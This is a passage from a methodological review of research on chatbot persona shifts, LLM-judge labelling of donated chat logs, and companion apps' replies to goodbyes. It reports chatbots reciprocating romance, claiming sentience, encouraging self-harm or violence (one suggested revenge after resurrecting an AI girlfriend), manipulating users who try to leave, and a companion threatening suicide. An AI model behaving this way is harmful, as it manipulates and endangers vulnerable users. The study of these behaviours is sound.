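Moore and colleagues also used software to find names, email addresses and phone numbers and replace them with invented ones. For the replay test, they added a manual check by eight researchers, but noted that some of the invented names came with professional titles that looked odd in casual chat. Names matter more here than in most research on conversation, because a reply that uses the name a user has given the chatbot may be the clearest sign of role adoption. Each name must have the same replacement throughout a conversation to preserve that sign.

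### The codebook and the judge

The team began by reading logs and listing recurring themes, with guidance from a psychiatrist. They drafted 53 codes and cut them to 28, 18 for chatbot messages and 10 for user messages. In three rounds of revision, people and a language model labelled the same messages, and the team revised the wording of the codes where the labels differed. Each code has a description and up to 12 positive and negative examples.

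The wording of each code's definition determines what a contingency measures. A love poem from the chatbot to the user counts as romance, but one written for the user to send to someone else doesn't. The code for sentience claims includes "I wanted this to happen" but leaves out "I understand what you are saying". The code for users who assign personhood is broader than its name suggests, because it includes any question that implies the chatbot might have feelings, such as "Do you feel angry?" Part of any link between a user's romantic message and a chatbot's sentience claim comes from the codebook, because it counts "I love you" from a chatbot as a sentience claim.

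The logs were too long to label by hand, so the team used a large language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to apply the codes. For each code, this LLM judge received the description, the examples, the target message and the three messages before it. It wrote a short rationale, copied supporting quotes and gave a score from 0 to 10. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match. For codes about harm and a few others, the team set the cutoff at 9 to reduce false alarms, accepting that more cases would be missed.

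### How well the judge did

For each code, the team drew ten messages that the judge had flagged and ten at random, making 560 in all. Three raters labelled each message without seeing the judge's answer. All the raters were study authors and knew the codebook.

The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which allows for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

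A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For chatbot romance, the judge and the human majority agreed on 19 of 20 messages, or 0.95. The agreement expected by chance was 0.51, so kappa was (0.95 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.90.

Across all codes, kappa was 0.566 between the judge and the human majority and 0.613 among the humans. The human majority agreed with 61% of the judge's flags (precision), and the judge flagged 96% of the messages the majority had marked (recall, or sensitivity).

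The recall figure is too high because half of the messages were chosen from those the judge had flagged, and that half had little chance of including its misses. In the random half, the judge found 19 of the 25 messages that the majority had marked, a recall of 0.76. Its precision there was only 0.39, and it flagged about 12% of the messages that the majority had rejected.

The codes most relevant to persona shifts varied widely:

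| Code | Kappa, judge and human majority | Kappa among humans | Judge's errors in 20 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1 false alarm |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 0.89 | 0.79 | 1 false alarm |
| User assigns personhood | 0.70 | 0.46 | 3 false alarms |
| User expresses romantic interest | 0.60 | 0.40 | 3 false alarms, 1 miss |
| User claims or implies chatbot is sentient | 0.42 | 0.34 | 5 false alarms, 1 miss |
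| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 0.25 | 0.38 | 9 false alarms |
| Chatbot expresses platonic affinity | 0.03 | 0.11 | 5 false alarms, 2 misses |

The judge did best on romance and sentience claims from the chatbot, the two outcomes that matter most for this subject. It did less well on the kinds of user message that are supposed to precede them. These differences are uncertain because each code had only 20 messages. The gap between 0.90 and 0.60 is the difference between one error and four, and a rough 95% interval for user romance runs from 0.25 to 0.95. The judge did so badly on platonic affinity that a contingency based on that code would mean little. The humans barely agreed with each other on it either, so the definition is probably at fault as well as the judge.

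Some of the mistakes, by both the judge and the human raters, are easy to understand. The judge counted "Roger that, Commander Data" as platonic affinity. It also coded a reply asking the user to put a knife down as discouraging violence towards others, although the user seems to have been the one in danger. Two of the three human raters decided that "I feel your feet on the Earth" did not claim an ability the chatbot lacks, but the team later thought it probably should have counted.

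For the two most sensitive user codes, two researchers checked every flagged message by hand. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts. Checking by hand is practical only for rare codes, and it removes false alarms but doesn't find messages the tool missed. For the other codes, Moore and colleagues recommended using the tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to label.

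### Errors that shrink a contingency

Suppose the true probability of a romantic reply is 0.60 after a romantic message and 0.10 after any other, as in the worked example in the previous section. The judge catches 80% of romantic replies and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, whatever the user wrote. These rates are close to those in the random half of the log study's check. The share of replies it flags is

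- after a romantic message: 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.52
- after any other message: 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.17

Labelling errors reduce the odds ratio from 13.5 to about 5.3, and the probability ratio from 6 to about 3. Labelling more messages won't correct this, because the same errors recur at the same rate.

Errors in the user code similarly distort the result by putting messages in the wrong row of the table. In the worked example, 50 of the 400 messages are romantic. If the judge correctly flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the others, it flags 80 messages, 35 of which aren't romantic. Even with perfectly labelled replies, the odds ratio falls to about 5.1. With both sets of errors, it falls to about 2.7.

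A lenient judge would have much the same effect. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that too many positive examples in a judge's prompt inflated its scores, but too many negative ones did not lower them. The tests used only one judge model. If the leniency applies equally after every kind of user message, it makes a real contingency harder to detect but doesn't create a false one.

### Errors that create a contingency

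It is worse if the errors depend on what the user wrote. Suppose 20% of replies are romantic in both conditions, so there is no contingency at all, and the judge catches 95% of them. After a romantic message, however, it reads romance into 25% of the other replies, compared with 5% after anything else. It now flags

- after a romantic message: 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.39
- after any other message: 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.23

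The odds ratio of about 2.1 comes entirely from the judge's errors. If one message in eight is romantic, this judge still labels 93% of messages correctly, so high accuracy does not prevent a false association. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) makes the same point about a model that is right 95% of the time but whose errors are related to the variables under study.

A judge that sees the user's message could easily make this kind of error. "I'm here with you, always" looks tender after "I love you" and helpful after a question about a broken printer. In the log study, the judge was instructed to use earlier messages only to clear up ambiguity, but ambiguous replies are where the problem arises. The human raters saw the same three earlier messages, so they may have had the same bias, in which case comparing their labels with the judge's wouldn't reveal it. The judge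 in the replay test, GPT-5.1, saw all the preceding messages in each excerpt.

No one has directly measured how large this error is. The nearest evidence comes from *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), which tested 12 models on yes-or-no judgements about code, online comments and meals. A run of earlier verdicts in the same conversation moved the next one by about five percentage points on average, and by roughly twice as much on items the model was already unsure about. Temkit varied the model's own past answers, not the text around the item, and recommended a fresh context for each item. The log study's prompt asked about one target message at a time, but the neighbouring messages might still affect uncertain cases in a similar way.

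The log study's own check is also too small to show whether the false-alarm rate differs between conditions. Researchers would need about 50 non-romantic replies in each condition to have a good chance of telling a rate of 25% from one of 5%. For chatbot romance, the check included nine such replies in total.

One remedy is to have the judge label each reply without the user's message, so that it can't infer romance from the message. But some replies make no sense alone. "Me too" is romantic after "I love you", and a judge given only the reply will miss that. Those misses would fall mostly after romantic messages and shrink the measured contingency, so a contingency that still appears under blind labelling is fairly convincing. An analyst could also have the judge label each reply twice, once after the real message and once after a neutral substitute, and have people label the replies whose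 two labels differ.

A second judge model is another useful check, because *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) argues that different models make different errors and can therefore bias a result by different amounts. On the chatbot codes used in the replay test, Gemini and GPT-5.1 had similar overall agreement with humans (kappas of 0.562 and 0.509), but they may still make different mistakes or make them after different user messages.

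### Correcting the numbers

If the error rates are known, an analyst can work backwards from the flagged share:

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the last example, this correction gives (0.39 − 0.25) / 0.70 and (0.23 − 0.05) / 0.90, both equal to 0.20, so the false contingency disappears. The correction works only with separate error rates for each condition. A single false-alarm rate averaged over all messages would be 7.5%, and using it would raise the odds ratio from 2.1 to about 2.6, further from the true value of 1.

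Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, combines the judge's labels with a smaller random sample that people have labelled. For a simple rate, the calculation is

corrected rate = share flagged by the judge in all messages + average of (human label − judge label) in the hand-labelled sample

In the example, the judge overcounts by 19 percentage points after romantic messages and by 3 after others, so both corrected rates are again 20%.

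Assuming the replies are independent, 200 hand-labelled replies in each condition give the corrected estimate a margin of error of about ±3.1 points after other messages, compared with ±5.5 from the hand labels alone. After romantic messages, the judge is so unreliable that including its labels widens the margin slightly, to ±5.8. *PPI++* (2023), a later version of the method, deals with this by adapting to the quality of the judge's labels. With only 20 hand-labelled replies, the original method's margin after romantic messages would be about ±18 points.

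Design-based supervised learning, set out in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), gives every message a corrected label. A statistical model first predicts the human label from the judge's label and other known facts about the message. For a message that people have also labelled, the analyst then adds

(human label − prediction) / probability that the message was chosen for hand-labelling

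If people label one message in ten, each prediction error they find counts ten times, to account for errors in the messages they didn't label. Poor predictions don't bias the result as long as the sampling probabilities are known and the human labels are correct. The analyst can also sample rare messages, such as declarations of love, at a higher rate.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on four datasets. On average, both came closer to the right answer than a small set of expert labels alone. Design-based supervised learning usually did better than the other method, but on one dataset it did worse than the expert labels alone. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels, and the log study had 20 per code.

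Their tests covered errors only in the outcome, but in a contingency analysis the judge labels both the user's message and the reply. People therefore need to label each message and its reply as a pair. The analyst can then correct the share of pairs in each of the table's four cells and calculate the odds ratio from the corrected shares.

Correction also makes real effects harder to detect. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 2,361 hypotheses using labels from 18 language models. Even with the best models, they reached the wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases, though newer models may do better. Corrections of this kind reduced false positives to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Errors were most likely for results close to the significance threshold, so an odds ratio of 13.5 is much safer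 than one of 1.3.

All of this assumes that the human labels are correct, which is hard to defend for user romance, where kappa among the humans was only 0.40. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, add a second stage in which an expert decides the labels for a random subset of the hand-labelled cases, and they use those decisions to correct the other human labels. In their experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using the expert's decisions alone. They define the true label as the one the expert procedure would assign, so the method can align a judge with a codebook but can't show whether the codebook defines its categories correctly.

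### Fiction and sincere speech

The Stanford-led team's codebook counts romantic role-play as romance, but its codes for delusional thinking exclude fiction, as well as sexual role-play unless the speaker explicitly endorses a delusion. Including role-play makes sense if the aim is to find everything that might deepen an attachment. But the romance code then combines persona shifts that users requested with ones they didn't, and a contingency for the requested shifts may reflect little more than the chatbot following instructions.

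The words of a reply often don't show whether it is role-play or sincere. In the replay test, Qwen's reasoning text treated one exchange as role-play, but neither the user nor a judge that sees only the visible reply can see that reasoning. The user may also have set up the story fifty messages earlier, outside the three that the log study's judge could see. One participant began by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character, so the same kind of message could be fiction one week and sincere the next.

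If researchers coded separately whether an exchange is openly fictional, they could report the contingency with and without those exchanges, instead of deciding in the definition of romance whether fiction counts.

### A code that assumes the answer

In the log study, the label for a chatbot's sentience claims is "bot-misrepresents-sentience", which presupposes that such claims are false. Whether any AI system could be conscious is disputed, and transcripts can't settle it. The full codebook uses a more neutral heading, "the assistant implies or claims it is sentient". The counts therefore measure how often a chatbot makes such claims, whether or not the claims are true. They don't include flat denials of sentience, which someone who thinks the question is open might also call misrepresentations.

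The code for sentience claims had a kappa of 0.89, against 0.25 for the code for misrepresented abilities. Part of the reason is probably that a labeller can spot a sentience claim just by reading the message, but has to know what the chatbot could do at the time to spot a false claim about its abilities.

Some messages are hard to label even with a neutral definition. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), one human coder described "I think about it all the time" as a very explicit reference to consciousness, although people also use the phrase loosely. Under the Stanford-led team's codebook, a chatbot asking "Do I feel angry?" counts as a sentience claim, but "I am the lattice, the echo, the spiral itself" does not, because it isn't clearly about mental states. Drawing the line elsewhere could produce a different contingency from the same log.

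## Logs donated by users who were harmed

Moore and colleagues studied chat logs from 19 users, containing 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. They found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was "7.4x more likely" to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Both figures are odds ratios. The probability of the chatbot expressing romantic interest rose from about 52% to 89%, a factor of 1.7, and the probability of it claiming or implying sentience rose by a factor of about 1.5.

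### The people and their logs

From September 2025 to January 2026, the team circulated a survey about how chatbots might unintentionally cause harm, and respondents could upload their chat logs. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit support group for people with such experiences, which removed identifying details before sharing the logs. Journalists referred some participants after investigating the events in their chats, and their reporting confirmed those events.

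The team excluded logs in languages other than English, logs that were hard to parse, such as images, and logs with no evidence of delusional thinking. The last rule meant they selected logs partly by something they also measured. The codebook can count a belief that the chatbot is sentient as a delusion, and a chatbot that says it has feelings may encourage that belief. Sentience claims are therefore probably much more common in these logs than in ordinary use, and we can infer little about other users from the base rate in this sample.

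Nine of the 19 logs included discussions of AI sentience, and nine included pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light. Fifteen users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, and all 19 treated it as a person at some point. One user began by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another had the chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality despite safeguards, then pasted it into several conversations and kept revising it. *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), a news article from Stanford HAI, which partly funded the work, reports that some participants' relationships and careers were ruined and that one died by suicide.

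Three users' logs make up 57% of all messages, and one of those users accounts for 31%, while five users supplied a single conversation each. Any rate calculated across all messages therefore depends mostly on the users with the longest logs. For example, romance appears in 21.5% of all chatbot messages, but the average of the 19 users' individual rates is only 9.1%, because romance was more common in the longest logs. Half of the conversations have 14 messages or fewer, but the longest has 5,067.

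*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the same logs, reports that ten users talked mostly to GPT-4o and one mostly to GPT-5. The model is unknown for the other eight. GPT-4o wrote 81% of the messages whose model is known. The log study had too little data from GPT-5 to show whether the two models behaved differently.

### The sequential model

The model uses two message codes, a source X (such as a romantic message from the user) and a target Y (such as a romantic message from the chatbot). Every message coded X is a trial if at least one message follows it. The trial succeeds if Y appears at least once in the next K messages, whoever wrote them. Moore and colleagues set K to 3 for the main results.

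Suppose a user writes "I love you" and the chatbot politely declines. The user then asks about dinner, and the chatbot answers with a recipe and a declaration of love. The trial counts as a success, exactly as it would if the chatbot had returned the declaration at once. The result therefore can't show whether the romantic reply came right after the user's romantic message or an exchange later.

To find out how often Y would turn up anyway, the team calculated a base rate for the whole window:

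base rate for K messages = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Here *p* is the share of messages with code Y, counting only messages from the party the code applies to. The term in brackets is the probability that one message lacks the code. Raised to the power K, it is the probability that all K messages lack the code, if the messages are independent.

With *n* trials, *s* successes and a window base rate of *b*, the estimated probability of Y after X is

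(s + 2b) / (n + 2)

The extra terms come from a Beta prior. A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a probability, and the team centred the prior on the base rate and gave it the weight of two imaginary trials. If a user move had occurred only three times and the chatbot had responded with romance each time, the estimate would be (3 + 2 × 0.52) / 5, or 81%, instead of 100%. The logs contain 24,678 romantic user messages, so two extra trials make no visible difference to that estimate.

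The model treats every trial as independent, which makes its confidence intervals too narrow. When user and chatbot alternate, most chatbot messages fall into the windows of two successive user messages. If both user messages are romantic, a single romantic reply can count as a success in both trials. With over 20,000 trials and a probability near 89%, the formula gives an interval of less than half a percentage point on either side, which is far too precise for data from 19 people pooled into one count.

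The paper also describes a third-order version, which uses three codes. It keeps only the windows after X that contain Y, and estimates how often they also contain a third code, Z. For instance, X could be a romantic message from the user, Y romance from the chatbot and Z a sentience claim. The prior is now centred on the ordinary probability of Z after X, so the comparison is meant to measure what Y adds. Y and Z can come in either order, or in the same message, as when a chatbot writes "I love you", which counts as both. The method therefore has little in common with a third-order Markov chain, despite its name.

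The third-order comparison can also show only a small increase if Y nearly always follows X. For example, if 89% of the windows after a romantic message contain romance from the chatbot, the windows with Y are almost the same set as all the windows after X. Even if every sentience claim were in the windows with Y, the probability of a sentience claim would rise by a factor of only 1/0.89, or about 1.12. Comparing the windows after X that contain Y with those that don't would show the difference more clearly.

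### What 7.4x means

Moore and colleagues say how much "more likely" the chatbot is to behave in each way, both in the paper's text and in the project's online summary. But they say in the figure's caption that it shows the odds ratio between the conditional and baseline probabilities, and the published counts show that the caption is right.

The paper gives the number of messages with each code but not the total for each party. Mehta and colleagues report 209,526 chatbot messages and 180,921 user messages, together about 1,100 fewer than the log study's total, a difference too small to matter here. The chatbots wrote 45,086 romantic messages, or 21.5% of their total. The base rate for a window of three is therefore 1 − 0.785³, or about 52%. An event with that base rate can become at most about 1.9 times as probable, so a ratio of 7.4 is impossible.

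As an odds ratio, 7.4 makes sense. A probability of 51.7% corresponds to odds of 0.517/0.483, or 1.07. Multiplying by 7.4 gives odds of 7.9, and 7.9/8.9 is a probability of 89%. The same steps work for the other published ratios:

| User move | Chatbot behaviour in the next three messages | Published odds ratio | Base rate | Implied probability | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses romance | Romance | 7.4 | 52% | 89% | 1.7 |
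| Expresses romance | Sentience claim | 3.9 | 56% | 83% | 1.5 |
| Assigns personhood | Sentience claim | 2.3 | 56% | 75% | 1.3 |
| Assigns personhood | Romance | 1.5 | 52% | 62% | 1.2 |
| Assigns personhood | Misrepresents its abilities | 1.3 | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |

Moore and colleagues published the counts but not the last three columns, which are calculated from them. Two base rates for user codes in their caption provide a check on the formula. Users expressed romance in more than 35% of three-message windows and assigned personhood "47.9% of the time". Applying the formula to the 24,678 romantic user messages and the 35,382 that assigned personhood gives 35.6% and 47.9%. The match shows that 47.9% is the estimated chance of users assigning personhood at least once in three messages, while they did so in 19.6% of individual messages.

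The probability ratio of 1.7 is close to the maximum, even though it is much smaller than 7.4. When the user expresses romance, the chance that three messages pass without any from the chatbot falls from 48% to 11%. The most accurate summary is probably that romance from the chatbot was already common in these logs and was close to certain soon after the user expressed it.

The ratios for sentience claims are harder to interpret because the codes overlap. Some of the 3.9 comes from replies of "I love you", which also count as sentience claims. When a user assigns personhood by asking "Do you feel angry?", any answer of "yes" is a sentience claim. Still, sentience claims were less likely after personhood messages than after romantic ones, possibly because chatbots often deny having feelings when asked but often answer declarations of love with "I love you too". The published ratios aren't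 enough to test this, but an analyst with the logs could remove the questions and the declarations of love and rerun the model.

### A base rate that is too high

The base rate makes these contingencies look smaller than they are, partly because the formula assumes that messages are independent. Romantic messages actually tend to come in runs. In the extreme case, all the romantic replies would belong to conversations in which every chatbot message was romantic. Each three-message window would then be either entirely romantic or not romantic at all, so the true base rate would be about 21.5%, not 52%. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is inaccurate and say that it should only reduce the measured difference.

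The other feature is the exponent, which assumes three chances for the chatbot to produce romance. When the two parties alternate, only two of the three messages after a user's message come from the chatbot. With an exponent of two, the base rate falls to 1 − 0.785², or 38%, for romance, and to 42% for sentience claims. The 89% stays the same, because it reflects what happened in the actual windows. The probability ratio for romance after romance therefore rises from 1.7 to 2.3, and the odds ratio rises from 7.4 to nearly 13. Two is also an approximation. Moore and colleagues note in their replay study that turns in these conversations don't always alternate, and the chatbots wrote about 16% more messages than the users did.

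With both corrections, the probability ratio for romance would be between 2.3 and 4.1, because the base rate over two chances would be 38% if romantic replies did not cluster at all and about 21.5% if they clustered completely. For sentience claims after a romantic message, the ratio would be between 2.0 and 3.5. The team could settle the matter without a formula by counting how many windows in the logs after an ordinary user message contain a romantic reply, and using that as the comparison.

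That count would also fix a smaller problem. The published base rate covers all messages, including those that follow romantic user messages, so the two groups being compared overlap. If the overall base rate is 38% and romantic messages make up 14% of what users wrote, then the rate after all their other messages is about 30%, and the ratio would be 2.9.

When a target code applies to the user's messages, the exponent can even reverse the result. According to the caption, users also expressed fewer delusions after romantic messages, with a ratio of 0.4, which implies a fall from a base rate of 39% to about 21%. But if turns strictly alternate, the user writes only one of the next three messages. The base rate would then be 15%, the share of all user messages that endorsed delusions, and 21% would be a small rise. Because turns did not always alternate, the safest reading is that the figure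 does not establish a change in either direction.

### Romance in longer conversations

Moore and colleagues also examined whether conversations went on for longer after certain kinds of message. For each code, they fitted a regression across all messages from the relevant party:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the code, 0 if not) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

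Because the outcome is a logarithm, *e*^β₁ is a ratio of remaining lengths. For example, a β₁ of 0.7 means about twice as many messages remain. Unlike the sequential model's intervals, the standard errors are clustered by participant, so they allow for messages from the same person being related.

Conversations tended to continue more than twice as long after a romantic message from either party as after other messages at the same relative position. They also tended to continue longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient (apparently more than 50% longer), misrepresented its abilities, or ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas.

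The regression shows that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations, but it doesn't test whether romance keeps people talking. Because it holds constant the fraction of the conversation completed, twice as many remaining messages means a conversation twice as long. At the halfway point, for example, 50 messages remain in a 100-message conversation and 500 remain in a 1,000-message conversation.

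Suppose chatbots turned romantic in every conversation that passed 200 messages, and that this had no effect on when users stopped. Romantic messages would then appear only in long conversations, and β₁ would be large and positive. In their abstract, Moore and colleagues write that these topics could promote over-engagement or result from it, but in their conclusion they write that relational themes "promoted" extremely long conversations, which is a stronger claim than the analysis supports.

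A better test would control for the number of messages so far. An analyst could take all the conversations that reached message 50 and compare those where message 50 was romantic with those where it wasn't. This would rule out the explanation in the last paragraph, though not the possibility that people who enjoy romantic chats also like long ones. Giving each conversation equal weight would also help, because in the published regression the longest conversation can supply thousands of data points, while a typical one supplies a handful.

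### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

The team used the same three-message windows to examine how chatbots responded to the 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts or a wish to harm themselves. The chatbots acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2% of these windows, discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one window can contain several kinds of response.

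After the 82 messages that expressed violent thoughts about other people, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 59.6% of cases, discouraged violence in 16.7%, and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%. In one of these exchanges, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then, if he still wanted to, take revenge with her at his side.

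The prior slightly changes these percentages. The 33.3% comes from 28 successes in 82 trials, which would be 34.1% without the prior's two imaginary trials.

These figures are more useful as percentages than as ratios to a base rate. Chatbots encouraged violence in only 179 of their 209,526 messages, so the base rate for three messages is about 0.26%, and 33.3% is about 130 times higher. That ratio is far larger than the 1.7 for romance, but much of it arises because chatbots rarely have occasion to encourage violence unless the user has brought it up. Comparing different responses to the same kind of message avoids this problem, and here the chatbots encouraged violence about twice as often as they discouraged it.

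That comparison depends on very few conversations and on an unreliable label. Only two of the 19 users wrote more than four violent messages. The researchers relied on the LLM judge alone to label the replies, and in the validation sample the human majority rejected seven of the ten messages the judge had flagged as encouraging violence.

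## Logs from companion apps and ordinary assistants

The Stanford-led team studied 19 people who had reported harm, so its figures can't show how often chatbots respond the same way to other users. Other researchers have examined companion apps, role-play platforms and ordinary assistants. None repeated the team's comparison for romance or sentience claims, but some measured how chatbots reply to one kind of message.

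### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Farewells are convenient to study because they are easy to recognise and have an obvious ordinary reply. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oguz-Uguralp and Kaan-Uguralp (2025) tested six apps with 200 conversations each. After the chatbot had answered four messages, the researchers sent a farewell picked at random from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people coded whether the chatbot's reply was emotionally manipulative, with almost perfect agreement.

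| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The published average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, a mental health and wellness app. Including it lowers the average to 31.2%. The researchers sent the farewells themselves, although the abstract calls them "real farewells". This is an advantage for measurement, because a user in a real log might be saying goodbye in response to something the chatbot had just written.

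About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Another fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, as in "I exist solely for you, remember?" This second kind of reply resembles the sentience claims in the log study and followed about 8% of farewells on the five apps. In other manipulative replies, the chatbot pressed the user with questions, hinted at something the user would miss, ignored the goodbye, or role-played physically stopping the user from leaving.

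These percentages are conditional probabilities, and the study gives no base rate to compare them with. For some tactics that hardly matters, since a chatbot can only object that someone is leaving too soon when they are leaving. But a companion chatbot may ask insistent questions or say it needs the user at any point in a conversation. The researchers could estimate a base rate from data they already have. Each conversation contains four replies from before the farewell, 4,800 in all, and coding those in the same way would show how much more common these tactics are after a goodbye.

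The gap between the apps is too large to be due to chance, as the margin of error is about 7 percentage points for PolyBuzz and 5 for Chai. Its cause is less clear, because the researchers talked to randomly selected popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai but made a new profile for each conversation on Replika. The rates therefore combine the effects of the language model, the company's instructions and the choice of character. De Freitas and colleagues cite the absence of manipulative replies on Flourish as evidence that an app's purpose matters, which is plausible but rests on a single app.

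All these conversations were short, so they can't show what happens when someone tries to leave after months. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), 16 people described romantic relationships they had with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25. The companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. Thirteen participants also shared parts of their chats, mostly when asked about key moments such as a memorable shared activity or a bedtime conversation. The study is good evidence that such replies occur in established relationships, but it can't show how often, because nobody counted the goodbyes that passed without incident.

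### What a clingy reply does to the user

De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether these replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The software answered with one of six fixed replies, assigned at random, and participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent |
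|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 |
| "No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 63 |
| "I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 |

Manipulative replies reportedly raised engagement "by up to 14x". The 3.60 messages in the last row are 15.7 times the 0.23 in the first, and the published figure seems to be the increase, (3.60 − 0.23) / 0.23, rounded down. As with the 7.4 in the log study, the multiple sounds more dramatic than the underlying difference, which is 3.4 messages and 82 seconds. The multiple is large because people who got a friendly goodbye sent almost no further messages.

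Part of the effect may come from ordinary turn-taking. "I want to say one more thing" practically requires the listener to ask what it is, and the researchers coded curiosity in the messages of everyone in that group who kept talking. A seventh condition, in which the chatbot said goodbye and asked a harmless question, would have separated the effect of emotional pressure from the effect of inviting a reply. Turn-taking can't explain the whole effect, though, because people also sent more messages after "No, you're not going" than after the friendly goodbye.

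Much of the extra conversation consisted of people trying to leave. Of the participants who sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they were going and 43% answered politely. The statistical analysis linked the extra engagement to curiosity and anger, not to enjoyment or guilt. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after 5 minutes of chat and after 15. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a newer summary, adds that people were less likely to be drawn in by curiosity when they sensed an intent to manipulate them.

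The log study left open whether romance prolongs conversations or simply turns up in long ones. De Freitas and colleagues assigned the replies at random, so their results show that an emotional message from a chatbot can make a conversation longer. But they showed this only for a minute or so with paid strangers, which is very different from conversations of several thousand messages.

### Emotional mirroring in shared conversations

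The closest thing to a full lag table for companion chatbots comes from the Reddit screenshots that Chu and colleagues collected. In a later version of the study, they paired each user turn in more than 17,000 conversations with the chatbot's next turn. They used a classifier to score every turn from 0 to 1 for eight emotions, including anger, sadness, joy and love. They then compared the strongest emotion in the user's turn with the strongest in the reply.

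All eight emotions got the same emotion back more often than chance would predict. The researchers measured the overall strength of the association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete):

V = √[χ² / (n × (k − 1))]

Here χ² is the chi-squared statistic for the whole table, *n* is the number of pairs and *k* is the number of categories, here eight. V was 0.180, rising to 0.230 when only turns in which the user expressed an emotion strongly (a score above 0.5) were kept. For a table with two rows and two columns, V equals the adjusted residual divided by √n, so the worked example in which 60% of romantic messages got a romantic reply has a V of 0.45. The mirroring is real but fairly loose. A χ² of 11,105 with a V of 0.180 implies a sample of about 49,000 pairs, enough to make even weak links between emotions statistically significant.

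Pooled figures like these could arise because some conversations are affectionate throughout and others are angry throughout. Chu and colleagues therefore compared the chatbot's reply to a strongly emotional turn with its own average in the same conversation. After a user's burst of love, the chatbot's love score was 0.073 above that average, and after a burst of joy, its joy score was 0.084 above it. The rise for anger was only 0.019. These figures are probably too low, because the description suggests that the average includes the reply being tested. A typical screenshot shows only about three chatbot turns, so that reply would make up about a third of its own baseline.

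Another of their tests is weaker evidence of turn-by-turn influence than it seems. They treated the emotions of the user and the chatbot as two curves. The curves matched better when both came from the same conversation than when the user's came from one conversation and the chatbot's from another. A shared mood throughout each conversation would produce the same result, even if neither party responded to the other turn by turn.

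The classifier measures emotion, not persona. "I love this song" may score high for love without being romantic, and a chatbot can calmly claim to be conscious. The replies to sexual, violent or harassing messages bear more directly on role adoption. Chatbots played along or flirted in 60–70% of replies to sexual and violent messages and 45% of replies to harassment, and they refused or deflected less than 10% of the time. The language model that sorted these replies matched human labels only 61% of the time, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Role-play was also one of the two main themes of the conversations, and a chatbot whose character draws a sword in a sword fight is continuing a role rather than shifting into one.

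The screenshots date from 2022 and 2023. Companies have since replaced many of the models behind them, so the screenshots may be weak evidence of how today's companions reply.

### Characters set before the first message

Character.ai users create characters for others to talk to, giving each a name, a greeting and, optionally, a longer description and definition. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected the texts that define 5.8 million of these characters and closely examined the 1,468 most popular and a random sample of 1,000. They also read 2,078 Reddit posts by users of the platform. Many of the intimate characters were boyfriends, husbands or other masculine love interests with some power over the user, in storylines like those of romantic fiction.

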